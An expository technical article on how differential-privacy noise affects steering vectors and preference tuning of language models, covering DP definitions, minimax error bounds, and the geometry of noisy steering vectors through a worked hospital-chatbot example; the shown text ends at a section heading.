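# Does noise added for privacy weaken the behavioral guarantees of alignment interventions?

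## Steering, preference tuning and differential privacy

An alignment intervention is a change developers make to a trained language model to alter one of its behaviors, such as how readily it refuses requests or how often it flatters the user (sycophancy). Two common kinds are steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it generates text, and preference tuning, which trains the model on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. Both learn from examples, which may be private. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from the result of a computation. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to a person from being in a dataset. Algorithms usually achieve DP by adding random noise, which also disturbs what the developers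 wanted the model to learn. The question is how much of the intended change in behavior remains.

A hospital might want its chatbot to be more careful about medication and have a thousand conversations between patients and the chatbot to train it on. *PSA* (Goel, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced private steering, starts from a case like this, in which a health or financial institution adapts a model with its own records and an outsider tries to find out whether a particular person's record was used. Deleting names is weak protection. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease, who asks a chatbot about switching drugs and worries about impulse control. Few people fit that description, even though the message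 contains no name.

### Steering vectors

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, its state at each token (a word or piece of a word) is a list of d numbers, called the activation. In the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, d is 4096. Contrastive Activation Addition, the usual way to make a steering vector, compares activations on a desired and an undesired answer to the same question.

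Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, walks through an example about short-sightedness. The question offers ten dollars now or a hundred dollars after a week. The researcher runs the model twice on this text, once with the letter of the impatient answer already filled in and once with the letter of the patient one, records the activation at that letter in layer 13, and subtracts the second from the first. Whatever the two runs share, such as the topic and the wording, largely cancels. Averaging the differences over n questions (250 in Braun's experiments) gives the steering vector:

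v = (1/n) · Σ [h(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − h(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻)]

Here h is the activation, pᵢ a prompt, and cᵢ⁺ and cᵢ⁻ the completions with and without the behavior. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) adds the precaution of randomizing which letter stands for which answer, since the vector may otherwise partly encode "A rather than B". To steer the model, the developer replaces h with h + λv during generation, leaving the weights unchanged. The multiplier λ sets the strength, and a negative λ steers away from the behavior.

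For the hospital, pᵢ would be a patient's question, cᵢ⁺ a careful reply and cᵢ⁻ a careless one. The steering vector is the average of a thousand private vectors, each with d coordinates. Without noise, the direction of such an average stabilizes within a few hundred examples. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that vectors from different random samples of 200 to 500 examples pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means identical), while those from samples of 5 to 30 varied widely.

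### Preference tuning

A preference record holds a prompt x, two responses, and a judgment of which is better. The standard statistical model for such judgments, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that every response has a hidden reward r and that people choose between responses according to the difference:

P(a₁ preferred to a₂) = s(r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂)), with s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A difference of 0 means a coin flip, and a difference of 2 means that people choose the first response about 88% of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which estimates r from the recorded judgments. They then train the language model π to earn a high reward without drifting far from a reference model π₀, usually the model as it was before this stage:

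maximize E[r(x, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's distribution over responses is from the reference model's, and β controls how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. The exact solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and then rescales, which shifts probability toward responses with higher reward.

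Direct preference optimization (DPO) turns this solution around. If the optimal model is a function of the reward, then the reward is also a function of the optimal model: r equals β · log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term drops out when one reward is subtracted from another, so developers can put the model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and skip the reward model:

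loss = −log s( β log[π(a_w|x)/π₀(a_w|x)] − β log[π(a_l|x)/π₀(a_l|x)] )

where a_w is the winning response and a_l the losing one. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, call DPO a standard method by now, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service offers it. Unlike steering, preference tuning changes the weights themselves, which can mean billions of numbers where a steering vector has a few thousand.

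### The privacy guarantee and the noise that buys it

A randomized algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differential privacy limits how much the probability of any result an attacker might see can change when one patient's conversation is swapped for another. The limit depends on the privacy budget (ε, δ). At ε = 0.1 the probabilities can differ by a factor of about 1.1, at ε = 1 by 2.7, and at ε = 8 by almost 3,000. The δ is slack for unlikely events. Kamath and Ullman (2020), in *A Primer on Private Statistics*, explain that δ has to be far below 1/n, where n is the number of records, because an algorithm that publishes δn randomly chosen records in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0. But *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models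 with Differential Privacy* (2023) gives 1/n or 1/(10n) as the typical choice in machine learning.

The Gaussian mechanism is the basic tool. It needs to know the sensitivity Δ, the farthest that the output can move, in ordinary Euclidean distance, when one record changes. Raw activation differences come with no convenient ceiling on their length, so one odd conversation could drag the average a long way. Clipping imposes a ceiling: the algorithm shortens any difference vector longer than C to length C. Replacing one record can then move the average by at most 2C/n. (Clipping has a price of its own, since it changes the average before any noise arrives.) The mechanism adds independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate, with standard deviation

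σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Suppose the hospital clips its thousand difference vectors to length 1 and chooses ε = 0.5 and δ = 1/10,000. Then Δ is 0.002 and σ is about 0.017. The noise is small in each coordinate, but there are 4096 coordinates, so its total length is about σ√d, or 1.1. The average of the clipped vectors has length at most 1, so the noise is longer than the average it is added to. However, the noise is spread over all 4096 directions, and the behavior may depend on only a few of them, so the length of the noise alone does not determine how much steering the hospital loses.

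The classical formula for Gaussian noise is proven only for ε below 1, as Balle and Wang (2018) point out in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*. For large ε the noise cannot keep shrinking in proportion to 1/ε, because σ has to stay above Δ/√(2ε). Balle and Wang derive an exact condition that can be solved numerically for any ε. Goel and colleagues state the classical formula for every positive ε, which is broader than the theorem. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) lists many papers that used the formula at settings where the noise was too small for the privacy they stated. The accuracy reported in such a paper therefore comes with a weaker privacy guarantee than the one claimed.

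Privacy losses add up, and composition theorems bound the total. If the hospital steers at four layers, with a separate noisy vector for each at ε = 0.5, the total is at most ε = 2, and the δ values add in the same way. Training takes thousands of noisy steps, and for that many steps simple addition gives a needlessly high bound. Advanced composition bounds the total ε of k steps by √(2k ln(1/δ)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1)/2, where δ is an additional term that is added to the steps' own δ values. For 1,000 steps at ε = 0.01 and an additional δ of 1/100,000, this bound is about 1.6, compared with 10 from addition. For the four steered layers, it is more than 5, so addition gives the better bound there.

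Post-processing a private output, which means computing something from it without going back to the data, preserves its privacy guarantee. Once the hospital has added noise to its vector, the chatbot can answer any number of questions without further weakening the privacy of the patients whose records went into the vector. Post-processing can also reduce the error in noisy outputs, as Balle and Wang do with statistical estimators that use the known distribution of the noise. But if a developer returns to the private conversations to choose λ or the layer, that is a new use of the data and uses up more of the privacy budget.

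### Whose data, and who adds the noise

The definition refers to "one record", so what it protects depends on what counts as a record. Label privacy protects only the judgment. Jiang and colleagues argue for it where the text is already public and only the choice could embarrass an annotator, as in a dataset where annotators compare machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. Label privacy would not protect the engineer with Parkinson's disease, whose secret is in the prompt. Cho and Sun therefore ask for record privacy, which covers the prompt, both responses and the judgment.

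But a patient who returns can contribute several records. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out that under record privacy, the people who contribute most get the weakest protection. If the hospital protects each record at ε = 0.5, a patient with ten conversations in the dataset has a guarantee of only ε = 5 for all ten together, and δ worsens even faster. User-level privacy treats everything one person contributed as a single unit. It can also be combined with label privacy. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) defines a version that protects all of a user's judgments and leaves the text public.

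The other choice is who adds the noise. In the central model, a trusted holder of all the data computes the average and adds noise once. This suits the hospital, which already has the records. In the local model, contributors randomize their own data before sending it, for instance by flipping a yes-or-no judgment with a known probability (randomized response). They don't have to trust a collector, but *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that this takes considerably more noise. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) defines a guarantee that is both local and covers a user's whole set of rankings, so any two sets the user might have submitted must lead to nearly the same distribution of outputs. Two papers can therefore both report ε = 2 for very different protections.

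### What a behavioral guarantee could mean

Differential privacy (DP) guarantees privacy but not behavior. An algorithm that ignores the patients' data and always returns a steering vector of zeros is perfectly private, but it leaves the chatbot's behavior unchanged. Kamath and Ullman require privacy to hold for every dataset, however unlikely, and treat accuracy as a separate requirement. A model with a valid privacy guarantee can even behave worse than one without it. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on Wikipedia articles, with and without DP. The private versions produced more false statements than the version trained without noise.

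"Behavioral guarantee" can refer to claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a behavior becomes more or less common on average over a set of test prompts. Steering often achieves this. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose steering settings for seven behaviors in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then tested them unchanged on new multiple-choice questions. Across 109 settings, the probability of the targeted answer moved in the intended direction by an average of 12 percentage points.

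The hospital would also want the shift to hold from prompt to prompt. Braun and colleagues tested steering on 36 behavior datasets and found a positive average effect, but the vector pushed the model the wrong way on about a third of prompts, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Changing the format can also undo an effect. In Raj's free-form tests, steering toward or away from sycophancy worked as intended, but steering in either direction raised the hallucination score. Privacy adds another source of variation because the noise is random. The hospital draws its noise once and deploys the resulting vector, which may perform badly even if the average over many draws is good.

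The hardest guarantee to establish is an upper limit on rare failures, for example that the chatbot suggests a dangerous dose in fewer than one conversation in 100,000. Average scores are almost useless for this, because if the rate rose from 1 to 50 in 100,000, average accuracy would fall by only about 0.05 percentage points. Formal results don't establish such a limit either. Cho and Sun prove a bound for private preference tuning, but it applies to the loss in average reward, adjusted for the KL penalty, and a model can satisfy it while failing badly on a handful of prompts.

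Most alignment interventions, private or not, have measured effects but no formal guarantee. Raj selected settings that kept losses on three standard benchmarks within fixed limits, and warns against reading those limits as guarantees of safe deployment. With a limit of three percentage points, the selected settings still cut accuracy on grade-school math problems, which were not among the three benchmarks, by an average of 10 points. The drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. In practice, then, noise can mostly weaken only a measured effect that was already uneven without it.

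### The share of effect retained

Papers on private alignment tend to report the gap between the private and the non-private score. That gap means little without the score of the untouched model, the one before the intervention. The share of effect retained takes it into account:

share = (private − untouched) / (non-private − untouched)

Suppose the hospital's chatbot gives careful answers 70% of the time without steering, 80% with ordinary steering and 78% with private steering. Ordinary steering gained 10 points and the noise removed 2 of them, so the share of the effect retained is 80%. If ordinary steering had reached only 73%, the same 2-point loss would have removed two thirds of the effect.

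Ramesh and colleagues scored generated articles by the percentage of claims that the original Wikipedia article supports. On articles about AI, the untouched model scored 32.9, ordinary fine-tuning 37.7 and private fine-tuning at ε = 16 33.8. The noise lowered the score by 3.9 points, leaving 19% of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. At ε = 8 the score was 31.6, below the untouched model's, so the share of the gain retained is negative. These ratios are unreliable because the whole gain is under 5 points and the uncertainty on each average is about as large. At ε = 16 the difference between private and ordinary fine-tuning was not statistically significant. On science articles the difference was significant, and the corresponding scores of 52.1, 56.1 and 53.6 mean that private fine-tuning retained 38% of the gain.

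## The least error any private average can have

A steering vector is an average of difference vectors. Adding Gaussian noise is one way to make an average private, but another method might lose less accuracy. Statisticians have worked out the least error any private method can have, in terms of the number of records n, the dimension d and the privacy budget (ε, δ).

### Minimax risk

Treat the hospital's n difference vectors as independent draws from a distribution P with mean μ. The hospital wants μ, the average over all the conversations it might have collected. It measures the error of an estimate by the squared distance to μ, averaged over the draw of the records and over the noise. Any algorithm can look good on one particular P: one that ignores the data and always returns the same vector v is perfect if μ happens to equal v. Minimax theory therefore judges an algorithm by its worst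 case over a stated class of distributions, and looks for the algorithm whose worst case is least bad:

R = min over private M of max over P of E‖M(X₁, …, Xₙ) − μ‖²

A lower bound of 0.1 on R means that every possible private algorithm has an expected error of at least 0.1 on some distribution in the class. *The Cost of Privacy* (Cai, Wang and Zhang, 2019) uses its title phrase to mean the gap between R and the same quantity without the privacy constraint.

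This section considers the class of distributions on the unit ball, so no vector is longer than 1. Clipping to length 1 guarantees this. If the hospital clips to length C instead, every squared error below is multiplied by C².

### The rates, in one set of units

Without privacy, the ordinary average has a squared error of at most 1/n, whatever the dimension. With central (ε, δ)-DP, the best possible squared error is of order 1/n + d/(n²ε²), up to logarithmic factors. The Gaussian mechanism achieves this by adding noise of variance 8 ln(1.25/δ)/(n²ε²) to each of the d coordinates.

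Papers state the matching lower bound in different units, and it is easy to be off by a factor of d. Kamath and Ullman use vectors whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, so every vector has length √d, and their rate is d/n + d²/(n²ε²). Dividing the vectors by √d puts them in the unit ball and divides squared errors by d. In these units, their theorem gives every (ε, δ)-DP algorithm with δ < 1/(96n) a distribution on which its squared error is at least the smaller of 1/6 and d/(2304n²ε²). (Their upper bound takes √d/n as the sensitivity, although replacing one such vector can move the average by 2√d/n. Its privacy term should be four times larger, which doesn't affect the rate.)

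The condition on δ excludes the algorithm that publishes δn random records in full. The average of those records has a squared error of about 1/(δn), which for large enough δ would beat the bound. How small δ has to be varies from theorem to theorem:

- Cai and colleagues need δ ≤ n^−(1+ω) for some fixed ω > 0, along with ε ≤ 1, d large compared with log(1/δ), and n at least a constant times √(d log(1/δ))/ε. In return they get the factor log(1/δ) into the lower bound, which then matches the Gaussian mechanism up to a constant.
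- *On the Gradient Complexity of Private Optimization with Private Oracles* (2025) assumes δ ≤ 1/(12nd) for a related bound on algorithms that read only part of the data.
- *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2014) needs δ to shrink faster than 1/n. Its bound is for the average of the records themselves, which a non-private algorithm would get exactly right, so all of that error comes from privacy.

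The minimum error is larger under pure DP, where δ = 0. Barber and Duchi (2014), in *Privacy and Statistical Risk*, prove upper and lower bounds of order 1/n + d²/(n²ε²) for bounded vectors, and adding independent Laplace noise to each coordinate achieves this rate.

For large n, local privacy gives an even larger error. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation*, show that the best squared error is of order d/(nε²) when ε is at most 1 and contributors randomize their data independently of one another. An ordinary average over nε²/d records would have the same error, so nε²/d is the effective sample size. Duchi and Rogers (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity*, extend the lower bound to every ε and to protocols with any amount of back-and-forth. They use coordinates of 0 or 1, so their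 bound of d²/(n · min(ε, ε²)) has to be divided by d to be comparable. Even at a generous ε = 8, with d = 4096, the local error is of order 512/n. Their theorem also covers δ > 0, but for fully interactive protocols δ has to be below roughly ε²/d² (about 2 in 100 million at ε = 0.4 and this d). If each message is private on its own, the δ values only need to sum to at most 1/2.

| Guarantee | Squared error for vectors of length at most 1 | Records needed before privacy costs less than sampling |
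|---|---|---|
| None | 1/n | – |
| Central (ε, δ)-DP | 1/n + d·log(1/δ)/(n²ε²) | d·log(1/δ)/ε² |
| Central pure DP | 1/n + d²/(n²ε²) | d²/ε² |
| Local DP, ε ≤ 1 | d/(nε²) | no number is enough |

The table leaves out constant factors, and no error needs to exceed 1, because an algorithm can always return the zero vector.

### Why an accurate average gives its records away

The lower bound for (ε, δ)-DP comes from an attack called fingerprinting or tracing. If a private average in many dimensions were too accurate, an outsider could use it to tell who was in the data, which DP rules out. The version below is Kamath and Ullman's, converted to the unit ball.

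Start with a hard family of distributions. Draw each coordinate of μ at random between −1/√d and 1/√d. Every coordinate of every record is then 1/√d or −1/√d, chosen independently with whatever probability makes the mean come out as μ. The attacker knows μ, sees the released estimate M(X), and holds a vector x that is either one of the n records or a fresh draw from the same distribution. The attacker computes the score

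Z = ⟨M(X) − μ, x − μ⟩

which is positive when the estimate misses μ in the direction of x.

For a fresh draw x, the expected score is zero because x is independent of the estimate. The score's standard deviation is at most 2a/√d, where a² is the expected squared error of M. The bound has √d in the denominator because independent vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

The fingerprinting lemma gives a lower bound of 1/3 − a² on the expected sum of the scores of the n records that went into the estimate. The ordinary average has positive expected scores because it contains x/n for each record x, so its error contains (x − μ)/n, which is correlated with x − μ. The lemma extends this to any algorithm, so an algorithm can remove the correlation only by making its estimate less accurate.

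With n = 1000, d = 4096 and no noise, a fresh draw from this family scores 0 on average and a record scores about 0.00067, both with a standard deviation of about 0.00036. An attacker who guesses "record" whenever the score is above the midpoint is right about 82% of the time. Barber and Duchi show that DP is equivalent to a limit on the error rates of all such tests. At ε = 0.4, no attacker can be right more than about 60% of the time, so the ordinary average is too accurate to satisfy DP at that ε.

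To get the bound, use privacy to limit the scores. Replacing one record barely changes the distribution of M(X), so a record's expected score can exceed a fresh draw's by only a little. For ε up to about 1, the excess is at most 2ε times the standard deviation plus 2δ times the largest possible score, which comes to 4εa/√d + 8δ. Summing over n records and comparing with the lemma gives

1/3 − a² ≤ 4nεa/√d + 8nδ

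If a² is 1/6 or more, the error is already large. Otherwise the left side is at least 1/6, and δ < 1/(96n) keeps the last term below 1/12. That leaves 4nεa/√d ≥ 1/12, which gives a² ≥ d/(2304n²ε²).

So the total score that an accurate estimate must produce doesn't depend on d, while the score that privacy allows each record shrinks as 1/√d. A larger d therefore requires more records or more error. Narayanan (2024), in *Better and Simpler Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Statistical Estimation*, presents the method as a general template and applies it to covariances. *On the Curse of Dimensionality in Private Sparse Covariance Estimation and PCA* (2026) states the same argument as a lemma that applies whenever some score is large in total but DP keeps it small for each record.

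Pure DP allows a simpler argument, called packing. Barber and Duchi take at least 2^d vectors in the unit ball, all at least 1/2 apart. For each vector ν, they consider data in which a record equals ν with probability p and zero otherwise, so the mean is pν. Datasets from two different ν differ in only about np records, so under pure DP the probability of any output differs by a factor of at most about e^(εnp). If an algorithm lands near the right mean half the time, it must also land near each wrong mean with probability at least ½e^(−εnp). The regions around the 2^d means don't overlap, so for p around d/(2nε) these probabilities would add up to more than 1. No algorithm can therefore land near the right mean half the time at that scale, and the least squared error is of order p², or d²/(n²ε²).

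This argument fails when δ is positive, because the additive slack δ can be larger than probabilities as small as 2^−d. Barber and Duchi's bound for (ε, δ)-DP stops growing once d passes log(1/δ), so the higher-dimensional bound needs fingerprinting.

### A thousand conversations in 4,096 dimensions

Let the hospital have n = 1000 difference vectors with d = 4096, clipped to length 1, and choose ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.0002. The sensitivity is 0.002, and the classical formula gives noise with standard deviation

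0.002 · √(2 ln 6250) / 0.4 ≈ 0.021

in each coordinate. Over 4,096 coordinates that makes a squared error of about 1.8 (or 1.64, if the noise is rounded to 0.02). Sampling error adds at most 0.001. Returning the zero vector would err by at most 1, so by this measure the textbook mechanism does worse than ignoring the patients altogether.

Some of that error is avoidable. Balle and Wang's exact condition, solved for the same budget, gives a noise standard deviation of about 0.0134 per coordinate and a squared error of 0.74. The hospital can also reduce the error by multiplying the noisy vector by a constant below 1, which doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. With the best constant, the worst-case squared error is 0.64 for the classical noise and 0.43 for the exact noise. But shrinking a vector doesn't change its direction, so it doesn't help a developer who steers with an adjustable multiplier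 λ.

The lower bound is of little use at these numbers. Kamath and Ullman's formula gives 0.000011, which is less than the possible sampling error, and their theorem doesn't apply anyway because δ = 1/(5n) is too large. They also didn't try to find tight constants in their proof. The theory does establish that, for a fixed budget, doubling the width of the activations doubles the smallest achievable privacy error, and doubling the number of records cuts it to a quarter, as long as the error is well below the cap.

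How many records would make privacy cheap? Setting the Gaussian mechanism's error equal to the sampling error 1/n gives

n = 8d · ln(1.25/δ) / ε²

or about 1.8 million. Exact calibration lowers this to roughly 740,000. Both figures flatter the mechanism, since they keep δ at 0.0002 while n grows. With 1.8 million records, that δ would permit an algorithm that publishes about 360 of them in full. If δ stays at 1/(5n), the classical formula puts the crossover near 3.5 million.

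The crossover is a demanding standard, though. With 10,000 records and δ = 1/50,000, the squared error from privacy is about 0.023, more than 200 times the sampling error. That is still tolerable if the true average has a length near 1.

Local privacy is too inaccurate to use here. In the optimal mechanism of Duchi and colleagues, each contributor first replaces their vector x with a unit vector along x or its opposite, with probabilities that keep the expected value equal to x. They then pick a random point on a large sphere, on the same side as that unit vector with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and on the other side otherwise. For the result to be unbiased, the sphere needs a radius of about 406 at ε = 0.4 and d = 4096. Every contributor therefore sends a vector at least 400 times as long as the original, and averaging a thousand of them leaves a squared error of about 165. Adding Laplace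 noise to each vector locally is even worse, because the error grows as d² instead of d.

### One number instead of 4,096

When the hospital wants a single number between −1 and 1, the privacy error is of order 1/(nε), or 1/(n²ε²) when squared, with no dimension factor. At n = 1000 and ε = 0.4, Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 0.007 and satisfies pure DP. The sampling error can be as large as 0.032. Barber and Duchi point out that ε can shrink as fast as 1/√n, also about 0.032 here, without privacy changing the convergence rate.

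Even local privacy is tolerable in one dimension. The squared error is of order 1/(nε²), so a thousand records give about the same accuracy as 160 would without privacy, up to a constant.

In the high-dimensional example, the noise along any single direction fixed in advance is also small, at 0.021, because the squared error of 1.8 is the total over 4,096 perpendicular directions.

### What the worst case leaves open

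The fingerprinting proof averages over randomly drawn means, so the lower bound limits how well any private algorithm can do across the hard family as a whole, not just on one unusual dataset. But the family is peculiar because all d coordinates are equally informative and independent, so knowing some of them tells an algorithm nothing about the rest. Duchi and Rogers note that their bounds also depend on independence, that correlated coordinates can allow faster convergence, and that the field needs measures of how difficult each particular problem is.

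The most useful exception is when the subspace containing the average is known in advance. If the hospital knew, without looking at the private data, that the average lies in a certain 50-dimensional subspace, it could project every difference vector onto that subspace and add noise only there. The squared error from the privacy noise would drop from 1.8 to about 0.022.

Data can also be nearly low-dimensional. Dagan, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Dimension-free Private Mean Estimation for Anisotropic Distributions*, assume that the algorithm is given the covariance matrix, which describes how much records vary in each direction. Their algorithm discards outlying records, then adds more noise in the directions where records vary more. Its privacy error is proportional to the sum of the standard deviations over all directions, divided by nε. If k directions have standard deviation 1 and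 the rest have 1/d, that sum is about k, however large d is. Dagan and colleagues prove that this error is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Pure DP algorithms can't exploit such structure, and the number of records they need still grows in proportion to d.

The algorithm needs the covariance to avoid a larger error. *Dimension-Free Private Mean Estimation is Impossible Without the Covariance* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) studies data that vary equally in k directions of a d-dimensional space and not at all in the others. If the algorithm isn't given those directions, and n·log n ≤ k, ε ≤ 1 and δ ≤ 1/n, its unsquared error is larger by a factor of about √(d/k), up to logarithmic factors. This is because, with so few records, each one points partly in directions that no other record shares. The algorithm has to hide that contribution, but the data don't reveal where unseen records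 would point, so it has to add noise in every direction. For 100 records that vary in 500 unknown directions out of 4,096, the factor is about 3.

Once n exceeds k + 1/ε, an algorithm can learn the subspace privately and the penalty disappears. A thousand records that vary in only 50 directions would be more than enough. But this works only if the data does not vary at all outside the subspace.

Sparsity helps in a similar way. Suppose only s of the d coordinates of μ are nonzero, but nobody knows which. Cai and colleagues analyze an algorithm called peeling, which picks the largest coordinates one at a time using noisy comparisons, adds noise to those it picked, and sets the rest to zero. Its squared privacy error grows as (s log d)² instead of the general rate's d². With 20 nonzero coordinates out of 4,096, the error is about 600 times smaller, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors.

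Their lower bound combines packing with a private version of Fano's inequality, a result from information theory. Privacy limits how much information an algorithm's output can carry about which of many well-separated candidates is the true one, and with little information the algorithm must often pick the wrong one. For pure DP, the resulting bound has the same (s log d)² dependence, up to logarithms. For (ε, δ)-DP, it replaces s·log(ed/s) with log(ε/δ) whenever log(ε/δ) is smaller, and Cai and colleagues leave open whether a stronger bound holds there. For local privacy in the non-interactive setting, Duchi and colleagues show that even with a single nonzero coordinate, the error grows in proportion to d log d, compared with log d without privacy.

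Real data may also fall outside the unit ball. Suppose the hospital wants the average of the unclipped differences and knows only that the k-th moment of their lengths, E‖X‖^k, is at most 1. Barber and Duchi's clipped Gaussian mechanism then has a privacy term of (d·log(1/δ)/(n²ε²))^((k−1)/k). At k = 2 this term falls only as 1/n, as fast as the sampling error, so adding records never makes the privacy error negligible by comparison. Narayanan proves that this kind of slowdown is unavoidable under (ε, δ)-DP for a class of distributions with moments bounded in every direction. For pure DP, *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error an algorithm can guarantee with probability 1 − ζ. The bound contains d + log(1/ζ) in place of d, so in 4,096 dimensions a one-in-a-million failure rate adds only about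 14 to d.

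## From error in a steering vector to change in behavior

Most of the hospital's private vector is noise, but the vector can still steer the chatbot if the behavior responds to only a few of the 4,096 directions.

### Aligned and sideways noise

Let μ be the true mean of the clipped difference vectors, m its length and u the unit vector along it. The hospital releases v = μ + z, where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.02 in each coordinate. (Sampling error is small enough to ignore here.) Such noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, so it splits into a part along μ and a part at right angles to it:

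v = (m + σg)u + z⊥

Here g is a standard normal random variable and z⊥ is the perpendicular part of the noise. The aligned part has a typical size of σ, or 0.02. The perpendicular part spans the other 4,095 directions, and its length is about σ√d, or 1.28. That length varies by only about 0.014 between draws.

Suppose m is 0.5. Adding v to an activation pushes it along the true direction by 0.5, give or take 0.02, which is an error of 4%. But the cosine between v and μ is only

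m / √(m² + σ²d) = 0.5 / √(0.25 + 1.64) ≈ 0.36

because the same vector also pushes sideways by 1.28.

| Length of true mean (m) | Push along it | Cosine | Angle | Sideways noise / push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 ± 0.02 | 0.15 | 81° | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 0.36 | 69° | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 0.62 | 52° | 1.3 |

The length m depends on how closely the clipped differences from different examples align. If every clipped difference has length 1, m² is the average cosine between two of them, so m = 0.5 means an average cosine of 0.25 and m = 0.2 means 0.04. If they aligned so little that m fell to 0.02, the push would have the wrong sign in about 16% of noise draws.

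Goel and colleagues, who use this noise level, explain some of their results by suggesting that the noise does not change the vector's direction significantly. That can't be right for activations with 4,096 dimensions, since the noise turns the vector by about 52 degrees even when m has its largest possible value. A better explanation is that the noisy vector still pushes activations in the original vector's direction.

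The low cosine does matter if the developer rescales the vector. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) scales the vectors for different behaviors to a standard length before applying the multiplier λ. If the hospital shortened its private vector to length 0.5, to match the non-private one, the push would drop from 0.5 to 0.18. A larger λ would restore the push but also bring back the sideways noise.

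### When sideways noise is harmless

Suppose a behavior score b, such as the log-odds of a careful answer, changes linearly with the activation:

b(h + λv) ≈ b(h) + λ⟨w, v⟩

where w is a fixed vector. If w has length 1, the noise in ⟨w, v⟩ has standard deviation 0.02 whichever way w points, and the other 4,095 directions have no effect on the score. This argument assumes that the behavior responds to one direction, that the response is nearly linear, and that the noise is small beside the activations, so that it doesn't disturb the rest of the computation.

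The first assumption is false for refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, even five-dimensional subspaces fail to capture refusal in general contexts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted refusal directions from 11 sets of prompts and found that the directions were geometrically distinct. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusals.

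The argument also holds when a behavior depends on more than one direction. With k directions, the noise within them has a length of about σ√k, which is 0.045 for five directions and 0.2 for a hundred. The noise would equal a push of 0.5 only at k = 625.

Behavior changes roughly linearly with steering strength only when the strength is small. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves for a simplified model that the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength grows, and finds mostly the same shape in real language models. On the flat ends of the curve, a 4% error in strength makes almost no difference. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, kept their multipliers at 0.5 or below when training a correction for steering vectors, because the response is roughly linear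 in that range.

### How long the activations are

Each block of a typical transformer normalizes its input, so it responds far more to an activation's direction than to its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains. The effect of the noise therefore depends on its length relative to the activation's.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a paper on moral reasoning in language models, gives a typical activation length of about 50 at layer 10 for models stored in 16-bit precision. Sideways noise of 1.28 is 2.6% of that length and turns the activation by about 1.5 degrees. In the same experiments, a steering strength of 2 in a Llama model was the same fraction of the activation length as a strength of 60 in a compressed Qwen model, whose activations had length 430. This implies that the Llama activations had a length of about 14, so the same noise would be about 9% of their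 length.

No single figure applies to all models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured activations at five layers and found that their length grew with depth by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J and 8.8 in Llama. At matching layers, the activations of GPT-J and Pythia were 5 to 20 times as long as Llama's. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) therefore states steering strength as a fraction of activation length.

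Comparing the noise with the length of the whole activation can also make the noise look smaller than it is. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a few coordinates take enormous values from layer 2 to layer 30 of LLaMA2-7B. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that the first token of a prompt can have a disproportionately long activation. When a few coordinates make up most of an activation's length, noise that is tiny relative to the whole activation can still be substantial relative to the remaining coordinates.

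The clipping threshold, C, can also affect the size of the noise. Goel and colleagues divide their clipped vectors by C, so the noise has length 1.28 regardless of the raw differences. If the hospital multiplies the result by C to restore the original strength, it multiplies the noise as well. With C = 10, the sideways noise would have length 12.8, about a quarter of the length of an activation of length 50.

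### What random directions do

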